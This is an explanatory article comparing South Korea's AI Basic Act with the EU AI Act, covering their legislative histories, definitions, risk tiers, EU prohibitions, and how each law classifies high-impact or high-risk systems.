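# South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act compared

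## What are the two laws, and how did South Korea come to borrow from Europe?

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act are what lawyers call horizontal laws, meaning that a single set of rules covers uses of AI as different as hiring software, medical devices, chatbots and power grid controls. Most countries that lead in AI rely instead on rules for particular sectors or uses, or on voluntary guidance. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by the Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026), cites the United States at federal level, the United Kingdom and Japan as examples. The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Basic Act, which many English-language sources call the AI Framework Act, has applied since 22 January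 2026. That same month, the news outlet Semafor reported a claim that European delay under United States pressure could leave South Korea the global leader in AI safety regulation.

The regulatory part of the Korean law follows the EU law closely enough that the two can be compared on most points, though the Korean law imposes lighter duties and much smaller fines. The legal frameworks around the two laws differ more than the texts themselves.

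### Legal form and regulators

The EU AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies and people in all 27 member states directly, without a national statute. The European Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but these do not bind courts. Companies can voluntarily follow codes of practice to show that they comply. If a company follows a harmonised European technical standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many systems. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI, it has also supervised certain AI systems.

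South Korea's rules consist of a statute, a decree and guidelines. The statute, an act of the National Assembly, states most duties in a few lines. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree of 21 January 2026, supplies thresholds, procedures and exemptions. A day later the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, published guidelines drafted by its subordinate agencies, including the National Information Society Agency's guideline on which systems count as high-impact and the AI Safety Institute's on safety. The decree is legally binding and the guidelines are only interpretive, although IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes both as "interpretive rather than legally binding". The statute lets the decree set details such as the amount of training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) at which safety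 duties begin, so the government can change that threshold without going back to the National Assembly. In the EU the equivalent numbers and lists are in the regulation and its annexes, though the Commission has a delegated power to amend some of them.

MSIT confirms on request whether a system is high-impact, investigates suspected violations, orders corrections and imposes fines. It is also responsible for growing the Korean AI industry. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), written for digital-rights groups that campaigned against earlier versions of the bill, reports that civil society doubted whether a ministry that leans towards industry should be in charge.

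### Definitions and parties

CSET's English translation of the South Korean Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It defines an AI system as an AI-based system that has varying autonomy and adaptability and infers results for a given objective, such as predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect real or virtual environments. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system in much the same way, as a machine-based system that operates with varying autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings.

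The two definitions are similar because both draw on the one written by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Korean lawmakers adopted it for international consistency, according to Chang and colleagues. But the EU text lists "content" among the outputs, while the Korean Act defines generative AI separately. The Korean definition also uses the phrase "AI-based", which makes it depend on the looser idea of human intellectual abilities. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists broad definitions as one of the law's structural flaws and recommends that the National Assembly narrow this one. The breadth probably matters less than it seems to, because the duties apply to narrower categories set out later in the statute. Most AI systems therefore carry few or no obligations, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*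 notes.

The two laws also name the parties differently. In EU law, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes, such as screening job applicants. South Korean law binds AI business operators, which either develop and provide AI or offer products and services that use it. A user under the Korean law receives an AI product or service, and may be a company rather than the person being assessed. An affected person is someone who faces consequences from the output, such as a job applicant or a patient.

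### From the 2019 strategy to the statute

In December 2019 the South Korean government published a national AI strategy that called for a basic legal framework for AI and took "allow first, regulate later" as its basic direction. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) gave the drafting to the National Information Society Agency and, between 2020 and 2023, convened four successive task forces of practising lawyers, scholars and other experts. According to the ministry, the first bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020.

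The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, nine months later. So South Korea's plan for a general AI law was its own, but it took the structure of the regulatory part from the EU. The borrowing had begun by August 2021, when the Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for Microsoft and other American firms, was already asking the Korean government to define "high-risk AI" more clearly. The EU institutions reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the member states followed in May. It entered into force that August.

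The Korean bills took longer. Members of the 2020–2024 National Assembly introduced eleven of them, following MSIT's drafting, and on 14 February 2023 a subcommittee approved a merged version that still contained the allow-first principle. Chang and colleagues, who read the minutes, found almost no debate on the main issues. Civic groups attacked the bill within weeks. In August the National Human Rights Commission, a state body, recommended that the Assembly delete the principle and add human rights impact assessments. MSIT gave up the clause and pressed the Assembly to pass the bill in time for the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended that month.

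The new Assembly started again. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the vote, lists nineteen bills: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint ones. Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty. The Science and ICT Committee merged them on 26 November 2024, after one public hearing and two subcommittee meetings. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that members of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee still disagreed on 17 December about the law's scope and about copyright in AI data. MSIT answered that follow-up legislation could deal with such matters, and the chairman also favoured passing the bill now and amending it later. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Although President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and been impeached by the Assembly earlier that month, the bill had what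 Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls overwhelming bipartisan support. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, when plans to amend it were already well under way.

### Why "high-risk" became "high-impact"

Until autumn 2024, the Korean drafts used the European term "high-risk AI". The merged bill replaced it with "high-impact AI". Lee Hae-min, a lawmaker and former Google employee, proposed the change. In The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*, Lee explained that the two terms cover much the same industries, but that a law about impact draws attention to people whom a law about services and their users would leave out. Lee's example was a celebrity whose voice was used to train a voice model, even though the celebrity had never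 used the product.

Jung Joon-hwa, a legislative researcher, gives a simpler reason in Bizhankook's *The Reasons Behind Growing Criticism of the “Ambiguous” AI Framework Act*: the committee wanted a neutral expression because "risk" sounded bad. In the same article, the lawyer Koo Tae-eon objects that an impact can be good or bad, and that the new word only confuses a concept identical to the EU's. The statute only partly supports Lee's reason, since it defines affected persons but addresses most of its concrete duties to users.

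The word had a precedent in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The act was part of a larger bill, C-27, which was in the news while the Koreans were drafting their law. Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023) describes the amendments that the Canadian government put to a parliamentary committee in November 2023. Park writes that the Canadian bill had a serious influence on the Korean legislation, including this term, and NYCU, a Taiwanese university's law site, also finds the Korean definition similar to Canada's. Lee did not mention Canada in the interview, so the evidence for influence is the shared vocabulary and Park's account. Bill C-27 expired when Canada's parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the vote in Seoul.

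### Why MSIT followed the European model

The EU's single market needs common rules so that goods and services can move between member states, which gave the EU a reason for a horizontal law that South Korea did not share. Park therefore looks for the Korean explanation inside MSIT, drawing on first-hand knowledge of the process. When the ministry asked experts about the Commission's proposal in 2021, he advised against copying it, arguing that a horizontal law would impose fairness standards on safety problems and safety requirements on questions of rights. The ministry turned down his advice. He later chaired a subcommittee of the Korean Association for AI and Law whose draft became the prototype for the government's own amendment plan. He also has a role in the presidential council on AI strategy, and government grants, including some from MSIT, funded his study.

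In Park's account, MSIT cared more about passing a law quickly than about writing it well. The public record supports this fairly well. In May 2024 one science minister warned that the window of opportunity would close if the Assembly did not act that month, and in December his successor urged it to pass the bill quickly for the country's sake. Park also gives a reason for the hurry that is unrelated to the ministry's self-interest, which is that the Korean public and press tend to blame the government after an accident if no law was in place. A ready European template suited a ministry in a hurry, although the process still took more than four years.

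Park's argument about jurisdiction is more speculative. MSIT absorbed an older communications ministry that had begun as a postal agency and gone on to regulate telephone carriers, and responsibility for AI went to the communications side of MSIT, not the science side. The agency had already extended its authority to internet providers and digital platforms by stretching the "value-added" service category in telecommunications law. Park argues that a horizontal AI law was the next step, since it gave MSIT authority over AI in every industry while other ministries competed for the same authority. He calls this "undeniably" a matter of bureaucratic rent-seeking. The institutional history makes that motive plausible but does not show that it was decisive. Separate rules for each sector would probably have needed the agreement of each sector's ministry, which again points to speed as the explanation.

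MSIT also struck a bargain by putting industrial promotion and regulation into one bill, so that each camp would get something from it. Park reports that MSIT officials have implied informally that promotion was the main purpose and that the regulatory articles were included to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers, who wanted an EU-style law with outright bans. Chang and colleagues, who belong to the camp that MSIT had to win over, give a compatible account. They write that in closed meetings with companies during the previous Assembly, the ministry said it had "minimally incorporated" the objections of civil society. Their agreement with Park on how the ministry behaved is more credible because Park thinks the law requires too much of companies, while they think it requires too little.

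The bargain also helps explain why South Korea's law is lighter than the EU's. South Korea has large digital platforms of its own to protect. Naver held about 63 per cent of the domestic search market in 2025 against Google's 30, and Park regards the survival of such firms as critical to Seoul's freedom to depart from the EU model. At a meeting MSIT held in April 2024, some participants said that a country with its own AI industry needed a different framework from the EU's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. Lee Hae-min, for one, wanted a law somewhere between the European and American approaches.

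The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) gave its rationale in *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the press release it issued when the bill passed. Citing the American executive order of 2023 and the EU AI Act, the ministry argued that leading countries were preparing AI norms favourable to themselves, and that South Korea needed a basic law to raise its competitiveness and give people grounds to trust the technology. It said the duties on high-impact and generative AI would prevent harm from technical limits and misuse, while settled rules would end uncertainty for companies and bring in large-scale investment. The minister, Yoo Sang-im, tied the law to the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Park would not dispute that promotion came first, but he attributes the rest of the law to the pursuit of votes and bureaucratic territory rather than to concern for trust.

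The Korean Act's promotional provisions have little counterpart in the EU AI Act, whose nearest equivalent is a chapter on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) and relief for small firms. The Korean Act requires MSIT to draw up a national AI plan every three years. According to the official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2025), Articles 13 to 25 provide for research support, technical standards, training data, special help for small companies and start-ups, the recruitment of specialists, expansion abroad, industrial clusters, demonstration facilities and data centres. About a third of the Act's 43 articles promote the industry, and only six, Articles 31 to 36, place duties on AI business operators. Definitions, committees, ethics provisions and penalties account for most of the rest. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026)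 reports that Korean lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is promotion, presumably because so few articles place duties on operators.

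## How does each law sort AI by risk?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use and imposes stricter duties where the possible harm is greater. The AI Basic Act instead sets duties for three kinds of AI, without grading them by possible harm, and imposes almost none on the rest.

### The EU's four levels and its separate track for models

The top tier of the EU scheme consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits. High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them only after meeting requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or border control. A third group carries only transparency duties, such as making clear to users that a chatbot is a machine. The Act leaves everything else, which is most AI, almost unregulated.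 The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* calls the two lower levels "limited risk" and "minimal risk". Those names are common in commentary, but the articles of the Act do not use them.

Even AI systems at the lowest risk level are subject to one duty, because Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to the providers and deployers of every AI system. It used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

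A system can belong to two levels at once, so the pyramid often used to depict them is slightly misleading. A chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that it is a machine. A technology's level can also depend on where it is used. Emotion recognition is prohibited in workplaces and schools, but it is high-risk when a shop uses it to gauge customers' moods.

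General-purpose AI models do not fit on this scale because they have no single purpose to classify. The Act therefore requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have extra duties. A product built on a model is classified separately under the four levels, so a company that makes both has two sets of obligations.

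### South Korea's three categories

Under South Korea's Act, AI is high-impact if it meets two conditions: it is used in one of the fields the Act lists, and it could significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Most of the bills before the National Assembly in 2024 had a cruder category, "high-risk-area AI". In an opinion of 31 October 2024, four civil society groups objected that AI used in a risky field is not always risky itself. The second condition in the final definition meets that objection.

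The law firm Cooley summarizes generative AI as AI that produces text, images, sound or video by mimicking the structure and features of its input data. It is subject to notice and labelling duties. The remaining category covers AI systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set in the Enforcement Decree and that meet the decree's other conditions. Operators of these systems have safety duties. The Act does not name this category, but Shin & Kim call it high-performance AI and Park calls it frontier AI.

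Under South Korea's law, high-impact status depends mostly on where people use the AI, generative status on what it produces, and the safety duties largely on how much computation went into training it. The law doesn't rank these categories, and a system can fall into all of them or none. Suppose a company sells banks a loan-assessment system built on a very large language model. Loan screening is a listed field and the model writes text, so the company would have to meet the high-impact duties, inform users and label the output. If the model's training passed the computation threshold, the company would also have to manage safety risks. Future of Privacy Forum describes the Korean classification as simpler than the EU's, which is true of the number of categories but less true of how they combine.

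Article 33 of South Korea's act also requires an operator to check in advance whether the AI it provides is high-impact, so even the seller of a harmless product has to consider the question.

The civil society groups objected to basing the law on "generative AI" because large models would also make predictions and decisions. They argued that the law should regulate general-purpose AI, as the EU does. Only one of the eleven bills they reviewed defined general-purpose models. The compute category fills part of this gap, although Park points out that it covers AI systems in general, not just general-purpose models.

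### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans cover marketing or using AI that distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, either through subliminal or deceptive techniques or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans companies and public authorities from doing this when the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. It also prohibits using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

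The other original bans concern biometric data, such as facial images. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security camera footage. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data to sort people by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Police may not identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, unless they are searching for missing people or certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locating suspects in listed serious crimes.

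The Digital Omnibus on AI added two bans. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates them to 2 December 2026. One ban covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and describe the resulting images as sexual violence, particularly against women.

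These bans work differently from the older ones because a general image generator could produce such material without anyone having designed it to. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. In effect, makers of general image tools must now build in safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using the system to produce such material.

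The AI Basic Act does not prohibit any use of AI. KLRI's official article headings, which include the January 2026 amendments, don't mention prohibited practices. South Korea classifies some uses that the EU partly bans as high-impact, and so permits them under conditions. These include analyzing biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests.

| Example | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
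| Spam filter | No duties beyond AI literacy | In no category, though the operator must check whether it is high-impact |
| Customer-service chatbot | Transparency duties only | Generative AI if it composes its answers, otherwise usually in no category |
| Emotion recognition of employees | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons | No ban; high-impact only if it feeds a significant judgment about the employee |
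| Social scoring by a public authority | Prohibited if it leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | No ban; high-impact if it significantly affects decisions such as eligibility for public services |

South Korea's law sometimes covers fewer AI systems than the EU's, even for mild duties. For example, the EU requires disclosure for an AI chatbot that picks from answers written by staff, because it interacts with people, whereas South Korea requires notice only for generative or high-impact AI.

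Emotion recognition is harder to place in South Korea. The civil society groups said in 2024 that the proposed lists left it out, and the enacted list does not mention it either. In CSET's translation, the list does include judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". But Park reports that MSIT's guideline limits the hiring examples to fully automated hiring, so a system that only gives a manager mood scores would probably not be covered. The guideline treats public services similarly. Kim and Shin (2025), in *Implications of the EU AI Act for South Korea’s Social Security System*, identify social scoring as the practice in their field that falls in the EU's "unacceptable" class. A Korean welfare agency that scored applicants on unrelated behaviour would face, at most, the duties for high-impact AI.

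### The argument over bans

In the October 2024 opinion, Minbyun (an association of progressive lawyers), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy noted that ten of the eleven bills contained no bans. The other bill, from the lawmaker Kwon Chil-seung, left the list of banned uses entirely to a presidential decree but wrote broad exceptions into the statute. The groups wanted the statute to name the banned uses, with narrow exceptions for each, as in the EU.

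The groups' best argument was their reply to people who thought AI was too young for bans. They said that companies will resist a ban once they have built the product, and that letting firms develop something the state may later outlaw does not help industry. They also asked whether South Korea's silence meant that it intended to allow social credit scoring, or face databases like that of Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from the internet.

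Jang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, describes a case in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026). The Ministry of Justice planned a system for airport immigration areas that would recognise faces and movements in real time and track "abnormal" behaviour. Public criticism stopped the project, but by then contractors had trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, including facial images and nationalities. Complainants could not prove that their data had been used, because the state would not confirm it. In 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint because the project had already ended. The contractors kept their intellectual property and promoted the technology's export to the United States.

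This is good evidence that remedies after the fact can fail, and therefore that the law should settle in advance what the state may build. It is weaker evidence for copying Article 5, because the EU's ban on real-time identification might not have stopped the project either. The ban applies to "publicly accessible" spaces, and the recitals of the EU AI Act exclude border control areas from that term.

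The National Human Rights Commission clearly favoured binding safeguards, but it is less certain that it supported an EU-style list of bans. Observers usually group it with the activists who wanted bans, and Park writes that it "largely echoed" them. But the recommendations he lists concern other matters: removing the allow-first principle, keeping the regulatory duties on schedule and strengthening the draft Enforcement Decree. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) likewise reports that the commission urged caution about suspending companies' duties. An earlier opinion, which the reporter Park Cheol-eung covered in *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*, warned of discrimination and surveillance and asked for human rights provisions in AI promotion laws.

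MSIT's argument is about regulation in general. According to the civil society groups, the ministry argued in 2024 that South Korea was at an early stage of adopting AI and should keep rules to a minimum. When the Act took effect, MSIT referred to "minimum necessary regulation" and to minimising obligations and sanctions in a press release that Park quotes. In response to the early-stage argument, the groups cited accidents and job losses, including a case in which an industrial robot crushed a worker after mistaking him for a box, and another in which a bank dismissed 240 call-centre staff after introducing AI. Article 5 would not have prohibited either system, so these examples are better evidence for stronger duties than for bans.

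Park defends restraint more fully. He argues that harms from AI differ from field to field and are hard to separate from the harms that existing laws already address, so general AI rules tend to duplicate those laws. This argument works against bans only to the extent that existing laws address the harms the bans would target.

### What other Korean laws already reach

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that existing laws continue to apply to AI businesses and services. Of the EU's bans, these laws most closely match those on sexual images. Lee recalls a 2024 scandal in which Korean Telegram users made sexually explicit content with AI, mostly of underage girls. South Korea's Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes makes it an offence to create sexual fakes of real people against their will, and a separate statute deals with sexual material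 involving minors. These laws are aimed chiefly at people who make, share or keep the images, while the EU ban also covers companies that sell the apps used to make them.

The Personal Information Protection Act partly covers some of the other practices. Since 15 March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it, according to the law firm Hwawoo. Someone who lost a benefit through automated social scoring could use this right. But it does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, and using it does not stop the system from being applied to other people.

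The same Act generally requires consent or a clear legal basis for processing personal data, which would make indiscriminate face scraping hard to justify. That protection may be shrinking. Jang says the government is pursuing a revision that would let companies use personal data to develop AI without consent if the data protection commission approves, and the Assembly has already allowed this for self-driving cars. Neither data protection rule specifically bans emotion recognition at work, manipulative AI or predicting crime from personality traits.

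## Which systems count as high-impact in South Korea and high-risk in the EU?

South Korea's law bans no use of AI, so its strictest rules on uses of AI are those for high-impact systems. On paper, this category overlaps a good deal with the EU's high-risk category, since both include hiring, lending, public benefits, energy, drinking water and medical devices. The overlap is smaller in practice because MSIT's guideline of January 2026 limits much of the Korean category to systems that act without a person, whereas the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not exclude a system just because a person is involved.

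### The Korean test

Under Article 2(4) of the AI Basic Act, the operator first asks whether the AI is for use in a listed field. Park gives ten:

- energy supply
- production of drinking water
- provision and operation of healthcare
- development and use of medical devices
- management of nuclear materials and facilities
- analysis of biometric data for criminal investigation or arrest
- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights or obligations, such as hiring and loan assessment
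- operation of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect nationals, such as who qualifies for a public service or what they must pay
- assessment of students in preschool, primary and secondary education

The operator then asks whether the system is likely to have a significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to pose a risk to them. An energy company's tool for tidying up its supply reports might fall within a listed area but would probably not meet this second condition. Manufacturing is not on the list, so an industrial robot is not high-impact AI however dangerous it is, and the robot that mistook a worker for a box would not have been either.

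Most of the fields on South Korea's list are fairly concrete, but the one on rights and obligations is open-ended because the words "such as" introduce hiring and lending only as examples. The government can also add fields by presidential decree, and some lawmakers have proposed bills that would widen the list.

### How MSIT narrowed the category

MSIT added automation as a criterion in the guideline on high-impact AI, in response to concern that the Act would overlap with existing laws. The statutory definition does not mention it. According to Park's summary, the guideline covers electricity supply, drinking water supply and hiring only where they are fully automated. Decisions about eligibility, ranking and costs in public services count only for certain fully automated services. Healthcare counts where medical professionals cannot actively intervene, and a medical device counts only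 if it is in the highest risk class. In transport, the guideline includes ships and aircraft that navigate themselves, and cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves under set conditions without a driver ready to take over.

A few entries have no such condition in Park's summary, including trains and railway systems, tests and student records in primary and secondary schools, and some loan assessments that AI significantly affects. The narrowing is therefore uneven, and is strongest in hiring and public services, where people most often use AI to advise a human decision-maker.

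According to Park, MSIT went further the day before the Act took effect, saying that few current uses of AI other than self-driving cars at Level 4 or above meet the definition, and that the high-impact rules are aimed at future risks. This is hard to reconcile with MSIT's own guideline, under which a school that marks exams with AI, or a bank whose loan decisions depend heavily on a model, would seem to qualify already. The statement is better evidence of how MSIT intends to apply the law than of what the law covers.

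A court could read the statute more broadly, but until one does, MSIT's reading will probably apply in most cases. Even operators of self-driving cars may have few duties under the Act, because the Enforcement Decree exempts them from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the relevant sectoral law. The same exemption covers operators of self-navigating ships, nuclear facilities and digital medical products.

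### The EU's product route

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale.

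The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed the definition of "safety component" because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

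AI that only assists users, improves performance, saves time or checks quality does not qualify unless safety is involved. Being part of a regulated product is not enough on its own.

The second way still applies to components that their makers sell as conveniences, which narrows the exclusion. An AI system that shortens waiting times for a lift has no safety purpose, but it would still be a safety component if a malfunction could make the lift move with its doors open. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) also reads the Commission's draft to mean that calling a component a "performance optimiser" does not exclude it if a realistic failure would create a physical hazard.

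The amendment also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It moves machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly. AI that keeps a factory robot from hitting people can still be high-risk, but the detailed requirements will be in machinery law, and the Commission must make them apply by 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft were already in that part of the annex. The EU and South Korea therefore both leave self-driving cars largely to vehicle law, although MSIT uses them as its main example of high-impact AI.

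### The EU's purpose route and its exception

Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named within each area count, though the Commission can amend the list under certain conditions.

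A system's intended purpose is the one its provider gives in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot or other all-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service will not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

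Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III purpose if it meets any one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example that could qualify | What would go too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different result |
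| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Spotting unusual grading by a teacher | Replacing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that an official needs | Recommending how to decide the case |

The exception never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Many Annex III systems are designed to do this, so the exception is of little use to them. The rule also protects people who are not the system's obvious subjects. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to check whether recruiters' decisions depart from past patterns. This could meet the third condition, but the exception is unavailable because the tool also evaluates the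 recruiters' personal characteristics.

A provider also cannot avoid the classification by dividing a system into harmless parts. The draft treats the parts as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone. It applies the same principle to AI agents that carry out linked actions.

A Korean operator therefore has to judge whether a significant effect is likely. In the EU, a system on the Annex III list is presumed to be high-risk, and the provider can rebut that presumption only by meeting one of the four conditions. Under the Commission's draft, the provider cannot argue separately that the system is harmless. This makes the EU test more predictable, but it also covers some systems that probably do little damage.

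### Does it matter if a person decides?

The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it cannot take the system out of Annex III. How people use a system can help show that it performs a procedural or preparatory task or improves finished work, but a provider cannot get an exemption just by telling customers to have a person approve each result.

MSIT's guideline leads to nearly the opposite result in hiring and some public services, where full automation is part of the test. This approach has some merit, since a person can catch a machine's mistakes by reviewing a case carefully. But a rule based on full automation gives companies a reason to add a reviewer even if the review is careless.

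The Commission released the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, and Paul, Weiss was still waiting for the final text after the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 24 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) says adoption is planned for the end of 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The Commission could still soften its examples, but the four conditions and the profiling rule are in the Act itself.

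### Comparing the lists

The table compares the uses in MSIT's guideline, as Park summarises it, with those in the EU AI Act.

| Subject | South Korea, under MSIT's guideline | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Fully automated electricity supply | Safety components in electricity, gas and heating supply |
| Water | Fully automated drinking water supply | Safety components in water supply |
| Healthcare | Services in which medical professionals cannot actively intervene | No general entry, but covers emergency call triage and eligibility for public healthcare |
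| Medical devices | Highest risk class | Devices that need third-party assessment |
| Nuclear power | Certain facilities | No separate entry |
| Biometrics | Certain uses in criminal investigation or arrest | Remote identification, sorting by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Work | Fully automated hiring | Recruitment and management of workers |
| Credit | Certain loan assessments that AI significantly affects | Credit scoring of individuals |
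| Insurance | No entry | Life and health insurance |
| Transport | Level 4 cars, self-navigating ships and aircraft, trains, certain facilities | Safety components in road traffic management; vehicles mainly under sectoral law |
| Public services | Certain fully automated decisions | Eligibility for essential benefits and services |
| Education | Tests, student records and exams in primary and secondary schools | Admission, assessment and detection of cheating at all levels |
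| Other policing | No entry | Lie detectors, reliability of evidence, profiling, risk of offending or becoming a victim |
| Migration and asylum | No entry | Lie detectors, risk assessment, applications, identification |
| Courts and elections | No entry | Assistance to judges, influencing votes |

The Korean statute is broader than the EU list in a few places. It names nuclear materials and facilities, and it lists healthcare as a separate field. Its entry on rights and obligations could also cover private decisions that Annex III leaves out. For example, a landlord's AI for choosing tenants is on the EU list only if it assesses their creditworthiness. A Korean court could reasonably find that the same system makes a judgment significantly affecting people's rights, though MSIT's guideline gives no such example.

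The EU list is broader than South Korea's in most of the areas where they differ. It includes universities and vocational training, while the Korean field for student assessment stops at secondary school. It covers emotion recognition and remote identification by private companies as well as by the police. The Korean list has no separate entry for asylum or visa decisions, and its entry for decisions by public bodies refers to those that affect "nationals", so it may not cover foreigners applying to stay. The Korean list also has no entry for AI meant to influence elections.

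### Who makes the decision?

Under both laws, the company first decides for itself whether its system qualifies. A Korean operator that is still unsure after the advance review under Article 33 can ask MSIT for confirmation. MSIT must answer and may set up an expert committee to advise it. Article 33 does not require the operator to record its own review or enter the system in a public register.

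EU providers have no equivalent right to an official decision before they start selling. They can ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or a national authority questions, but they remain responsible for the assessment. If a provider relies on the Article 6(3) exception, Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before the system goes on the market. The European Commission expects the document to describe the system's purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the condition that exempts it and show that it does not profile people. Authorities can request this assessment, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

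Article 6(4) requires documentation only when a provider claims an exemption for a system with an Annex III purpose. A company that concludes its product has no such purpose does not have to document that conclusion. The Korean duty to review is wider, since it applies to any AI that an operator provides, but it leaves less evidence.

Providers must also register exempted systems in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this requirement. The European Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, after what Paul, Weiss describe as pushback from the EU's data protection bodies. Providers must still enter the system's purpose and the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds or list the member states where the system is available. Outsiders will see that a company has claimed an exemption but learn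 little about why, although national authorities can still request the full assessment.

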